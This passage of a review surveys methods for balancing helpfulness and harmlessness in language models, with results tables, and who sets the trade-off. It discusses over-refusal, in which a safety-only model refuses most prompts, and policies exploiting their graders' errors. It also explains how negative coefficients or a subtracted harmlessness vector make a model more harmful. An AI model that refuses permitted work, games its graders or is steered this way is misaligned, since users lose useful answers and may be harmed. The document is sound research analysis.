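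Training the four copies of Llama 3.1 8B took 4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 31 hours for Rewarded Soups and 19 for Safe RLHF. The combined model refused 10% of harmless factual questions, about half the rate of those two methods. But when Liang and colleagues built the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the refusal rate rose to 70%. The low refusal rate therefore comes more from DPO than from the vectors.

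Reinforcement learning also made the vectors much less repeatable. Liang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and compared the vectors' directions on a scale where 1 means identical. Vectors built with DPO scored 0.999, while those built with reinforcement learning scored 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness, so a coefficient of 1 could have a quite different effect after each run.

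Leaving out the two bad copies lowered Llama 3.1 8B's harmlessness score from 3.25 to 1.27 and its helpfulness score from 2.00 to 1.45. The bad copies can add something new because their directions are only partly opposite to those of the good copies, with similarities between −0.47 and −0.71, where −1 would be exactly opposite. The drop in scores doesn't quite show that the bad copies supply better directions, though. If the good and bad changes are about the same size, subtracting one from the other also makes the vector 1.7 to 1.85 times as long, and a larger coefficient on the good copies alone might recover some of the gain.

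### A model that takes the balance as an input

Yang and colleagues' own method, also called Rewards-in-Context, needs only one policy. A program scores every answer in the training data with the reward models and writes the scores into the prompt. The policy then learns by imitation to produce the answer that received those scores. For the lock-picking request, full instructions might follow a prompt with a high helpfulness score and a low harmlessness score, and a refusal might follow one with the reverse. After training, the developer sets the balance by writing the desired scores into the prompt.

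Few answers in the original data scored well on both qualities, so Yang and colleagues had the policy write new answers to prompts that specified high scores. They discarded the answers that scored poorly on everything and trained the policy on the rest. The method took 153 GPU hours with two rounds of this.

The developer still has to turn a balance such as 70/30 into a pair of scores. The obvious rule gives each quality a score in proportion to its share. Yang and colleagues' rule requests the top score for any quality with at least an equal share and lowers only the others. If scores run from −2 to 2, the two rules give these requests:

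| Helpfulness/harmlessness balance | Proportional rule | Yang and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 70/30 | 0.8 and −0.8 | 2 and 0.4 |
| 100/0 | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 |

The proportional rule did worse in the experiments. At 50/50 it requests an answer that is average in both qualities, and the policy can imitate the many mediocre answers it has seen. The better rule's weakness is requests like the lock-picking one, where no answer deserves top marks for both qualities. The policy then has to respond to a pair of scores it never saw with that kind of request.

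Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the balance into the network's parameters instead of the prompt. Their method freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to each matrix in the network. The correction is a sum of ten simple patterns, each with its own strength:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} + s\,\big[\,m\, u_9 v_9^{\top} + (1-m)\, u_{10} v_{10}^{\top}\big]$$

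$W_0$ is the frozen matrix, each $u_i v_i^{\top}$ is a pattern, and each $\sigma_i$ is a strength learned in training. The last two patterns are for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their strengths are the developer's balance, $m$ and $1-m$, multiplied by a scale $s$ that is also learned. Fixing the scale by hand gave much worse results at every value the researchers tried, from 1 down to 0.00001.

For each batch of training data, the program draws a balance at random, inserts it into the network and trains on the matching weighted sum of rewards. The policy is therefore trained at balances between the two extremes, unlike the copies in Rewarded Soups.

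Zhong and colleagues tested both methods on helpfulness and harmlessness with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They measured the area each method's curve encloses, where larger is better. With reinforcement learning, Panacea scored 915 and Rewarded Soups 517. With DPO, the researchers measured how accurately the models ranked existing answers instead of scoring the models' new answers. The methods were then almost level, with Panacea at 0.322 and Rewarded Soups at 0.319. Panacea's large advantage may therefore depend on the training method, the measure, or both.

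Panacea also beat eleven models that the researchers had trained separately, one for each balance. The researchers suggest that learning about one balance helped Panacea with the others. A model trained for one balance should in principle match a model trained for all of them, so the separate runs had probably not produced the best policies. Separate runs are a useful standard for these methods, but they aren't the true Pareto front.

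The Panacea paper proves that the method recovers the whole front if its policies can represent any distribution over answers and training finds the best policy for every balance. The paper calls these assumptions easy to satisfy. That seems optimistic, because Panacea corrects each matrix with a combination of ten patterns, and only two of their strengths change with the balance.

### A written setting

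A developer can use a number to set how much harm to accept, but not which kind. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number with a written description of what the model may and may not produce, called a safety config. The developer adds the config to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. One example, for a games company, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A school for locksmiths could allow lock-picking instructions and still forbid advice on burglary.

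To train a model to follow such descriptions, the researchers defined eight categories of risk and wrote ten templates for permitting any combination of them, which gives 2,560 possible configs. They paired each training prompt with several configs, some that allowed the request and some that didn't. For every candidate answer, they added up penalties: a small one for each allowed risk, a medium one for failing to address the request and a large one for each forbidden risk. The model then learned to prefer answers with lower penalties. The config determines which risks get the large penalty, but the penalty formula is fixed, so the developer still sets part of the trade-off before training.

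The researchers left three kinds of risk (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of training and used them to test unfamiliar configs. They compared the trained Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary version, which received the config and five example answers in its prompt. An answer counted as "safe" if it stayed within the config.

| Model | Configs | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
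| Ordinary, with examples | Familiar risks | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Trained to follow configs | Familiar risks | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary, with examples | New risks | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained to follow configs | New risks | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training roughly doubled the share of answers that were useful and stayed within the rules, but it also nearly tripled the share that were useful and broke them. The researchers' overall score lets one fully helpful safe answer cancel one equally helpful unsafe answer, and by that measure the trained model easily beats the ordinary one. A developer who thinks an unsafe answer does more damage than a safe one does good might disagree with that ranking. The ordinary model comes out ahead if one unsafe answer outweighs about seven safe ones on familiar risks, or about four and a half on new risks.

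In a separate test, human judges rated 77% of the trained model's answers to 200 prompts as helpful and safe, and 8% as helpful but unsafe. The model still had trouble when the config allowed only part of a request. In the lock-picking case, a config might let the model explain how locks work but forbid it from giving steps to open one.

### Combining probabilities during the answer

Shi and colleagues keep a separate policy for each quality and leave their parameters alone. At every step, each policy gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and a program combines the probabilities. Their method, multi-objective decoding, relies on the formula behind DPO, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\pi_1$ is the best policy for reward $r_1$ and $\pi_2$ is the best policy for $r_2$, then

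$$\pi_1^{\,m}\;\pi_2^{\,1-m} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\; e^{\,\left(m r_1 + (1-m) r_2\right)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the best policy for a weighted sum of the two rewards. So in theory, multiplying the probabilities this way gives the policy that retraining with those weights is meant to produce.

Suppose the model can give only the full answer or the partial one. The helpful policy gives the full answer 80% of the time and the harmless policy gives it 10% of the time. At a coefficient of 0.5, the full answer gets $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.283$ and the partial answer gets $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.9} = 0.424$. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 40% and 60%. Other coefficients give:

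| Coefficient on the helpful policy | Coefficient on the harmless policy | Full answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | 80% |

The same rule can make a compromise the most likely response, even when it is not the most likely under either policy. Suppose the helpful policy gives the full answer 70% of the time, the partial answer 29% and the refusal 1%, while the harmless policy gives the full answer 1% of the time, the partial answer 29% and the refusal 70%. At equal coefficients, the partial answer gets 63%, because each policy gives the other's most likely response only a 1% probability.

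The formula applies to whole answers, but the program has to choose one word or fragment at a time, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can make answers worse. Their program always takes the most probable option. If it chose between the two lock-picking answers in a single step, it would always give the partial answer below a coefficient of about 0.61 and the full answer above it.

In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, combining the policies' probabilities did better than averaging their parameters, and slightly worse than retraining for each balance with a variant of DPO. The policies can differ in size as long as they divide text into the same fragments, but the developer has to keep every policy in memory and run them all for each fragment. The extra memory is modest if the policies are small corrections to one shared model.

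### A multiplier for a frozen model

Chittepu and colleagues start with a frozen model and a limit on average harm. Their method, Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), only has to find the multiplier $\lambda$, and it does so without training the model. In the simplest use, the model writes 20 answers to a request, the reward and cost models give each answer scores $r$ and $c$, and a program returns the answer with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

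Because the DPO formula gives the best policy for any multiplier, substituting it into the constrained problem leaves only one unknown:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{\,(r - \lambda c)/\beta}\Big] + \lambda b$$

The inner average covers the frozen model's answers to one prompt, the outer average covers prompts, and $b$ is the harm limit. The function is convex (bowl-shaped), so it has no false minima. Its slope at any multiplier $\lambda$ is $b$ minus the average harm of the matching policy, so the minimum is where average harm equals the limit, or at $\lambda = 0$ if the policy there already meets the limit.

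Average harm never rises as $\lambda$ rises, so the program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. Take the three lock-picking answers with the same starting model as in the drift-penalty example, a limit of 0 and a $\beta$ of 1. Starting with the interval from 0 to 2, the search goes:

| Multiplier tried | Average harm | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 | Raise it |
| 1.5 | −0.94 | Lower it |
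| 1.25 | −0.38 | Lower it |
| 1.125 | +0.13 | Raise it |

A few more steps reach 1.154, the matching weight given earlier for this case.

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated LARA on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of those prompts and used a value near the top of the resulting range. This took about two minutes. A developer who wants a different limit can rerun the search on the same scored answers.

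The frozen model's own answers restrict how far this can go. For Llama 3.2 3B, tightening the limit had these effects:

| Harm limit | Multiplier | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | None works | – |

A limit of −5 can't be met because the program can only pick from answers the model has written, and the model's 20 attempts included too few that were safe enough. Near the strictest limit that can be met, tightening the limit slightly multiplies the penalty on harm by ten.

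LARA moves most of the computation from training to use. Every request needs 20 answers and two sets of scores, and the developer can't save money by reducing the number of answers later, because a multiplier calibrated on 20 answers is too aggressive when there are fewer to choose from. The guarantee also covers only average harm. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF's fine-tuned model had a better trade-off than LARA, despite LARA's extra work on each request.

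A program can avoid writing 20 complete answers by steering the model one fragment at a time, but it then has to score unfinished answers. In the LARA experiments, scoring fragments with a reward model for partial or complete answers produced unhelpful results, while predicting the finished answer's score worked better. The prediction method comes from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which presents flexibility as an advantage of control during generation but also reports that alignment techniques improved safety inconsistently. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* adds a running record of how the answer so far stands against the safety constraint. With fragment-by-fragment steering, LARA's multiplier is a reasonable starting point but no longer guarantees that the constraint is met even on average.

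### Uneven and unreliable settings

With these methods, equal changes in the coefficient rarely produce equal changes in behaviour, so moving it from 0.4 to 0.5 may have a different effect from moving it from 0.5 to 0.6. When Rame and colleagues averaged two image-captioning models, one quality score changed in a straight line with the coefficient and the other followed a curve. In that experiment, using the desired trade-off weight as the coefficient came close to the best result, as did choosing the coefficient by testing on separate data. Shi and colleagues warn that the relationship between the weight and the coefficient can be complicated, so copying the weight may give a poor model.

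A mixture can also perform worse than every model in it. Shi and colleagues combined the probabilities of three models, trained for coding, safety and general quality, which scored 41.7, 26.2 and 27.4 on a coding test when used alone. The combination scored 22.0 with nearly equal coefficients, below all three, but 45.1 when the coding model's coefficient was 75%, better than any of the models alone. A developer who tried only the nearly equal mixture could have wrongly concluded that the method fails at coding.

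The problem gets worse as more qualities are added. When Zhong and colleagues added conciseness to helpfulness and harmlessness, most of the averaged models behaved almost the same, even with very different coefficients. Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and psychological support to a 3-billion-parameter model. All four qualities scored higher than in the starting model, but the added vectors lowered harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67, even though its own coefficient hadn't changed. Adding only the psychological support vector lowered honesty below the starting model's level.

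Whether a setting appears to work can depend on the judge. When Chittepu and colleagues raised LARA's multiplier, scores from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models changed clearly, but GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same best-of-20 answers barely changed. The researchers attribute this difference to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, since its two scores had a correlation of 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That probably explains part of the difference, but the change in the answers may also be too small for a reader to notice. The researchers didn't ask people to compare the answers.

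### Turning the setting towards harm

Someone can also adjust the balance in the wrong direction. In the two-answer example, the formula allows a coefficient of 2 for the helpful policy and −1 for the harmless policy. The full answer's share then rises from 80% to 99%, because the negative coefficient makes answers less likely the more probable they are under the harmless policy.

Shi and colleagues tried this with real models:

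| Helpful coefficient | Harmless coefficient | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.28 | −8.26 |
| 2 | −1 | 7.45 | −11.96 |
| 5 | −4 | 7.49 | −14.88 |

The combined model became much more harmful and stayed about as helpful, although nobody had trained a harmful policy. The information about what to do wrong came from the harmless policy. At the most extreme setting, averaging parameters produced only a repeated word, but that failure was accidental and can't be relied on as a safeguard. Preference vectors work smoothly with coefficients down to −1, so anyone who has the starting model and the harmlessness vector can make the model more harmful by subtracting the vector.

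Models that take the balance as an input have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could write harmful scores into the prompt, and recommend additional checks and filters. Zhang and colleagues propose that the provider review every safety config, accept configs only from authorised people, and give everyone else a version of the model with the config already in place. These controls work only while the provider runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who can download a model trained to follow configs can write a new config for it.

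## Which design does best in direct comparisons?

No design consistently does best. Several studies have trained rival designs on the same model and data, but each new method tends to win in its own paper, and some of these methods do badly in other papers. There is stronger evidence that averaging the parameters of two copies of a model, one trained to be helpful and one to be harmless, usually does worse than training a model for the chosen balance, and that changing the training data can matter more than changing how training combines the scores.

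### How gradient balancing works

Some recent methods change the training step instead of the reward. Each score has a gradient, which lists how fast the score would change as each parameter increases. The gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness can point in partly opposite directions, so a step along their sum may raise one score and lower the other.

An older technique, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), looks for a step that raises both. It blends the two gradients, $g_{\text{help}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$, so that the result is as short as possible:

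$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\; \big\| \alpha\, g_{\text{help}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{safe}} \big\|^2$$

If the shortest blend of the two gradients has length zero, no small step can improve both scores, so training stops. Otherwise, a small step along the blend raises both scores, and they rise at the same rate if the blend uses some of each gradient.

This equal pace is a problem when one score has nearly peaked and the other can still improve a lot. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore divide each gradient by its length before blending. Each score then rises in proportion to the length of its original gradient, which they treat as a sign of how much the score can still improve. A second version of GAPO divides by the square of the length, which strengthens the effect.

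Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (4, 0) and a harmlessness gradient of (−1, 1). Steps of equal length would then have these effects:

| Direction of the step | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the gradients | +3.79 | −0.63 |
| MGDA | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| GAPO, first version | +1.53 | +0.54 |
| GAPO, second version | +2.22 | +0.28 |

GAPO has no setting for the balance. The variant P-GAPO adds one by scaling the gradients to equal length and summing them with weights such as 0.8 and 0.2. This works much like a weighted sum of rewards, except that doubling a score doesn't change its influence. P-GAPO no longer ensures that both scores rise. In the two-parameter example, an 80/20 balance in favour of helpfulness lowers harmlessness.

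### GAPO against three other designs

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on prompts from the Safe RLHF project. They used that project's reward and cost models both to score answers for training and to grade the answers to about 8,200 test prompts. Harmlessness is the negative of the cost score, so answers with harmlessness above 0 count as safe.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Safe answers |
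|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, first version | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, second version | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

GAPO beats Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harm, but the comparison put Safe RLHF at a disadvantage. The researchers set its harm limit at 0, which the starting model already met with an average harm score of −1.78, even though 31% of its answers were unsafe. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier on harm therefore fell quickly, so training barely reduced harm. A fairer comparison would have set the limit near −7.9, GAPO's average harm score, and checked which model was more helpful.

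The comparison with weighted sums is more informative because it covers four balances. P-GAPO did better at the two moderate balances, while the weighted sum did slightly better at the two lopsided ones. Both beat Rewarded Soups, the parameter-averaging method, along its whole front. Yang and colleagues had also found, on a different model, that separate weighted runs beat averaging, so this result is among the more trustworthy.

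GPT-4o also judged answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 red-teaming ones. The first version of GAPO again beat Safe RLHF. GPT-4o rated it clearly above the second version, although the training models had scored the two almost equally on Anthropic's prompts, with averages of 11.19 and 11.23.

### Going beyond the average of two copies

Parameter averaging may do badly partly because it doesn't move far enough from the starting model. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, trained a helpful copy and a harmless copy with DPO, averaged them, and then added further multiples of the changes each copy had learned. For two Llama models, the best result was

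$$\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + 1.75\,\Delta_{\text{harmless}} + 0.50\,\Delta_{\text{helpful}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between a copy's parameters and the starting model's. In an ordinary average, the two coefficients add up to 1. Here they add up to 2.25.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Lower costs are safer.

| Model | Helpfulness | Cost |
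|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.54 | −10.18 |
| Helpful copy | 3.70 | −11.12 |
| Harmless copy | 2.21 | −11.24 |
| Average of the copies | 2.83 | −11.02 |
| PEO | 12.06 | −12.24 |

The PEO model scored more than three times as high for helpfulness as the copy trained only for helpfulness, which suggests that the copies had learned too little. When asked how to hide a dead body, the copy trained for harmlessness recommended discretion and hiring a professional, while the PEO model told the user to contact the authorities. Training the copies for longer might have produced some of this gain, but the experiment doesn't test that.

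PEO also had more chances to find a good setting, because the search allowed up to 252 combinations of coefficients for PEO and seven for averaging. The Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models guided the search and also scored the final test. The test prompts were new, which rules out simple memorisation, but the search could still have found settings that exploit those models' errors.

Whether PEO does better than Safe RLHF depends on the prompts. On Anthropic's prompts, the PEO version of the first Llama model scored 13.59 for helpfulness, with a harm score of −12.67 (lower is safer). The third-round Safe RLHF model scored 2.12 and −15.03, so it was safer but much less helpful. On AlpacaEval, PEO was better on both scores.

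### Winners that fail elsewhere

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes PAMA, a form of gradient balancing that needs much less computation. PAMA measures how far each answer beat expectations on each score and credits the answer with only the smallest margin. An answer that beats expectations by 3 on harmlessness and 1 on length gets a credit of 1, while an answer that falls short on either gets 0.

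PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum and a variant of MGDA on both positive tone and length in eight runs with GPT-2, a very small model. With Llama 2 7B, the researchers ran each method once, rewarding harmlessness and long answers. PAMA scored 0.44 for harmlessness, compared with −0.13 for the weighted sum and −0.28 for the MGDA variant. But its answers averaged about 440 characters, compared with 750 for the weighted sum and 1,270 for the MGDA variant. He and Maghsudi describe PAMA as consistently superior, although its higher harmlessness score with Llama 2 7B came with shorter answers. None of these experiments measured helpfulness.

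PAMA did far worse in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), which tested nine methods on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, eight of the methods made answers shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from its peak. PAMA, the ninth, failed to learn at all, possibly because few answers beat expectations on all three scores at once.

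The same training procedure gave very different results on Qwen3 1.7B. Seven of the nine methods improved all three qualities. Accuracy declined only under the fixed weighted sum, and PAMA failed again. Changing the base model therefore affected the results more than switching between most of the methods.

Lu and Jiang show that a small training step raises the score for a quality when answers with a higher combined reward also tend to score better on that quality. Qualities that are easy to improve can dominate the combined reward, so that a harder one improves less. Harmlessness may dominate helpfulness in this way. Their method gives a quality more weight when its link to the combined reward becomes too weak. On Qwen2.5, final accuracy was 0.435 with this method and 0.358 with the fixed weighted sum.

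*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares the full range of trade-offs each method achieves, called its front, instead of single models. Its method, MAESTRO, writes a balance such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" into the prompt and gradually shifts training towards the balances the model handles worst. MAESTRO produced the best front on most tasks in 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the GPU time needed for a separate training run for each balance.

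They also found that a poor choice of training balances can ruin a similar method. Training mostly on nearly equal balances worked for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the front collapsed for humour and helpfulness. Training mostly on lopsided balances restored it. A rival method can therefore lose a comparison because its default settings don't suit the task, even if its basic design is sound.

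### Is the limit in the prompts?

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that training data causes the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness, because each prompt usually tests only one quality. They trained a Llama 3 model with DPO and tested its harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and its helpfulness on AlpacaEval.

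| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Safety only | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.00% | 68.32% |
| Both, from 16 sampled answers per prompt | 99.52% | 54.41% |
| Both, from 64 sampled answers per prompt | 99.42% | 54.33% |

For the last two rows, the model wrote many answers to each prompt, and the researchers generally paired the best safe answer with the worst unsafe one. Raising the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 64 didn't help. On pure safety prompts, over 30% of answers received the lowest helpfulness score regardless of how many the model wrote. If none of 64 answers to a request for bomb-making instructions is both safe and useful, DPO has no such answer to learn from.

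Their method, MORA, changes the prompts. A language model combines a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one, for example by asking how to balance the equation for burning methane and then, "by the way", how to make a bomb. The steps are:

1. The researchers pick safety prompts that usually get unhelpful answers and pair each with a random ordinary request.
2. A language model writes four combined versions of each pair, and the model in training answers each version eight times.
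3. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labels the answers, and a reward model scores them.
4. The researchers discard versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, they keep the one with the largest gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and use those two answers for DPO.

This produced 5,856 examples, which replaced the pure safety data. When trained on both qualities together, with a different helpfulness dataset from the one in the table, MORA reached 96.54% harmless answers and a 79.13% helpfulness win rate. Of the two strongest rivals, one reached 95.00% and 69.06%, and the other 94.03% and 70.06%. AdvBench has 520 requests, so MORA's harmlessness lead over the safer rival is only eight answers. Its helpfulness lead of about nine points over the more helpful rival is more substantial.

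The order of training also mattered. MORA's helpfulness win rate was 73% when safety came before helpfulness and 64% in the reverse order. Harmlessness was above 99% either way.

MORA removes one cause of the conflict between safety and helpfulness, but the two can still conflict. The safety-only model's win rate of 35.90% was measured on ordinary requests, most of which have answers that are both safe and helpful. Its training had made it worse at requests with no real trade-off. MORA reduces this side effect by teaching the model to refuse one part of a message and still answer the other.

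The lock-picking request can't be split into a harmless part and a harmful one. Adding a question about boiling eggs would teach the model to answer that question, but not how much to explain about locks. The tests don't measure this either, since a model could score well just by refusing on AdvBench and answering on AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. Llama Guard 3 both labelled the training answers and graded the answers on AdvBench.

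Still, other evidence supports their emphasis on data. In *VC-Soup* (2026), a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored 2.37 for helpfulness and −2.56 for harmlessness. Filtering those comparisons for consistency between the two values before training changed the scores to 2.10 and 0.12. Merging models as well raised them to 2.20 and 0.57, so filtering alone accounted for about 86% of the total harmlessness gain.

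### Why the rankings are fragile

A recurring weakness in these comparisons is that the graders were also used in training, so the policy may have learned to exploit their errors. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* reduces this risk by training with 4-billion-parameter reward models and grading with separate 32-billion-parameter ones. It also holds every policy to the same distance from the starting model, so none can score higher simply by changing more. The new method did not beat ordinary weighted-sum training when the model wrote one answer, but it did better when a program picked the best of several.

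Refusing prompts also raises a model's safety score. In the GAPO experiment, the model trained only for harmlessness reached 99% safe answers by refusing most prompts.

Averaging the two scores doesn't solve this, because the ranking depends on how much weight each score gets. GAPO's first version easily beats the model that mostly refuses when both scores count equally, but it would lose if harmlessness counted three times as much as helpfulness.

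The experiments on GAPO, PEO, PAMA and MORA also used small models, with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. Earlier work found that larger preference models often lose less accuracy when they learn both principles together. The differences between designs might therefore shrink, or their ranking might change, in the much larger models that companies release.

### What a fair test would look like

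A fair test would start every method from the same model, with the same labelled data and a similar computing budget. Each method would get the same number of tuning attempts, ideally by people who want it to do well. Researchers would then train or adjust each method at several balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, and compare helpfulness at the same measured rate of harm. Safe RLHF, for example, would run with several harm limits, not just one that the starting model already meets.

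The prompts should include ordinary questions, plainly harmful requests and many requests like the lock-picking one, where a partial answer may be best. Graders should judge the same answers for both helpfulness and harm, and separately record whether each is a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. People should do at least some of the grading, and any automated grader should be one that wasn't used in training or tuning.

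Detecting small differences also requires large samples and repeated training runs. If a model gives safe answers to 90% of 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way. Repeating the comparison on several base models would show whether a method's advantage comes from its design or from the base model.

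## Who sets the trade-off in each design, and when?

The developer has the most say over the trade-off in nearly every design, and in three of them it has to set the trade-off before anyone uses the model. Annotators have more influence than the formulas show, because their labels determine what a value such as zero harm means. OpenAI and Anthropic now also train models on long written guidance, under which the company fixes some limits, businesses and users can change many of the defaults, and the model weighs the rest as it answers.

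| Design | Setting | Who holds it | When they fix it | Does a change need retraining? | Can an outsider read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended preference model | Data share, plus each annotator's idea of harm | Developer and annotators | During data collection | Yes, of the preference model and the policy | The share, if the developer publishes the data; the ideas of harm, hardly |
| Fixed formula | Trade-off weight, or the rules behind it | Developer | Before reinforcement learning | Yes, of the policy | Yes, if the developer publishes the formula and explains the scores |
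| Harm limit | The limit, plus the position of zero | Developer for the limit; guidelines and annotators for zero | Zero during labelling, the limit before the policy's training | Yes, of the policy, and of the cost model too if zero moves | The number, easily; its meaning, only with the guidelines and labels |
| Adjustable balance | Mixing coefficient, requested scores or safety config | Whoever runs the model | After training, as late as each answer | No | Only if the operator discloses it |
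| Written guidance | Ranked rules and defaults | Company for the rules, businesses and users for many defaults, the model for the rest | Rules before training, defaults during use | Usually for the rules, not for the defaults | The text, yes; the rewards that teach it, mostly no |

### How much the annotators decide

Bai and colleagues let workers use their own intuitions about what "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

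The researchers first recruited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. By the time they vetted these workers, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and didn't check whether their choices between answers were sensible. They kept working with those who did well and later hired more people elsewhere.

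In a later check on about 320 comparisons, workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, and sampling error alone is about five points either way. The figure doesn't separate helpfulness from harm, so it doesn't measure how often the two groups disagreed about harm.

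The data is still useful despite the low agreement. The largest preference model, trained on all the workers' data, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, probably because pooling cancelled some individual mistakes. But pooling can't cancel a view that most of the workers shared, and when 20 people supply most of the data, a shared view may be quite unusual outside the group.

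The researchers did settle one matter of principle themselves, telling workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. Workers still often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. An instruction like this affects the trade-off only as far as workers have the time and knowledge to apply it.

OpenAI took a more prescriptive approach in May 2024, when it introduced the first version of its Model Spec, which it planned to use as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF. Such guidelines give the company more control over what counts as harm, and outsiders can read the definition. Annotators still have to judge whether a particular answer fits the guidelines.

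### What the engineers' numbers depend on

In Safe RLHF, the researchers choose the harm limit, but the guidelines and the workers' safety labels determine where zero lies.

In the lock-picking example, the best policy under a limit of 0 was 20% full answers and 80% partial ones, and annotators had about a 27% chance of calling the partial answer unsafe. If the developer adds home security to the list of harm categories and that chance rises to 60%, the partial answer's harm score rises from −1 to about +0.4. If the other two scores stay the same, the best policy under the same limit becomes 88% partial answers and 12% refusals, with no full answers.

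Someone who saw only the limit would conclude that the developer's tolerance for harm hadn't changed. Dai and colleagues released the data and training code from all three rounds, so outsiders can see what the annotators marked as unsafe. A company that published its limit but kept its labels private would reveal much less than it appeared to.

A fixed formula leaves more of the decision with the developer. Rule Based Rewards start from a written ranking of answers. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated about the desired behaviour, and they leave that process out of scope. This is reasonable for a paper about a training method, but a reader can follow every step of the formula without learning who the stakeholders were, what they disagreed about, or why refusing a certain kind of request ranks above complying with it.

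Rame and colleagues object to fixing trade-offs before training because doing so shifts responsibility to engineers. The objection is fair when an engineer picks a weight of 0.7 and nobody else reviews it. But their own method, Rewarded Soups, still involves engineers in the decision. Somebody has to choose the rewards before training, and an engineer may well pick the mixing coefficient afterwards. Parameter averaging does let whoever decides compare finished models, and show them to other people, before committing to one.

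### Which conflicts the Model Spec ranks

OpenAI's Model Spec resolves many conflicts according to who gave an instruction. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that these values frequently conflict and finds that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged.

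日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the five levels of authority in OpenAI's revised Model Spec. "Developer" here means a business that builds on OpenAI's models, not OpenAI itself.

- **Root:** OpenAI sets these rules, and no instruction in a conversation can override them.
- **System:** OpenAI sets these too, but can vary them with the product or the user's age.
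- **Developer:** A business can change these defaults in its own application.
- **User:** A user can switch these defaults off with an explicit instruction.
- **Guideline:** These give way when the context makes it clear that they should.

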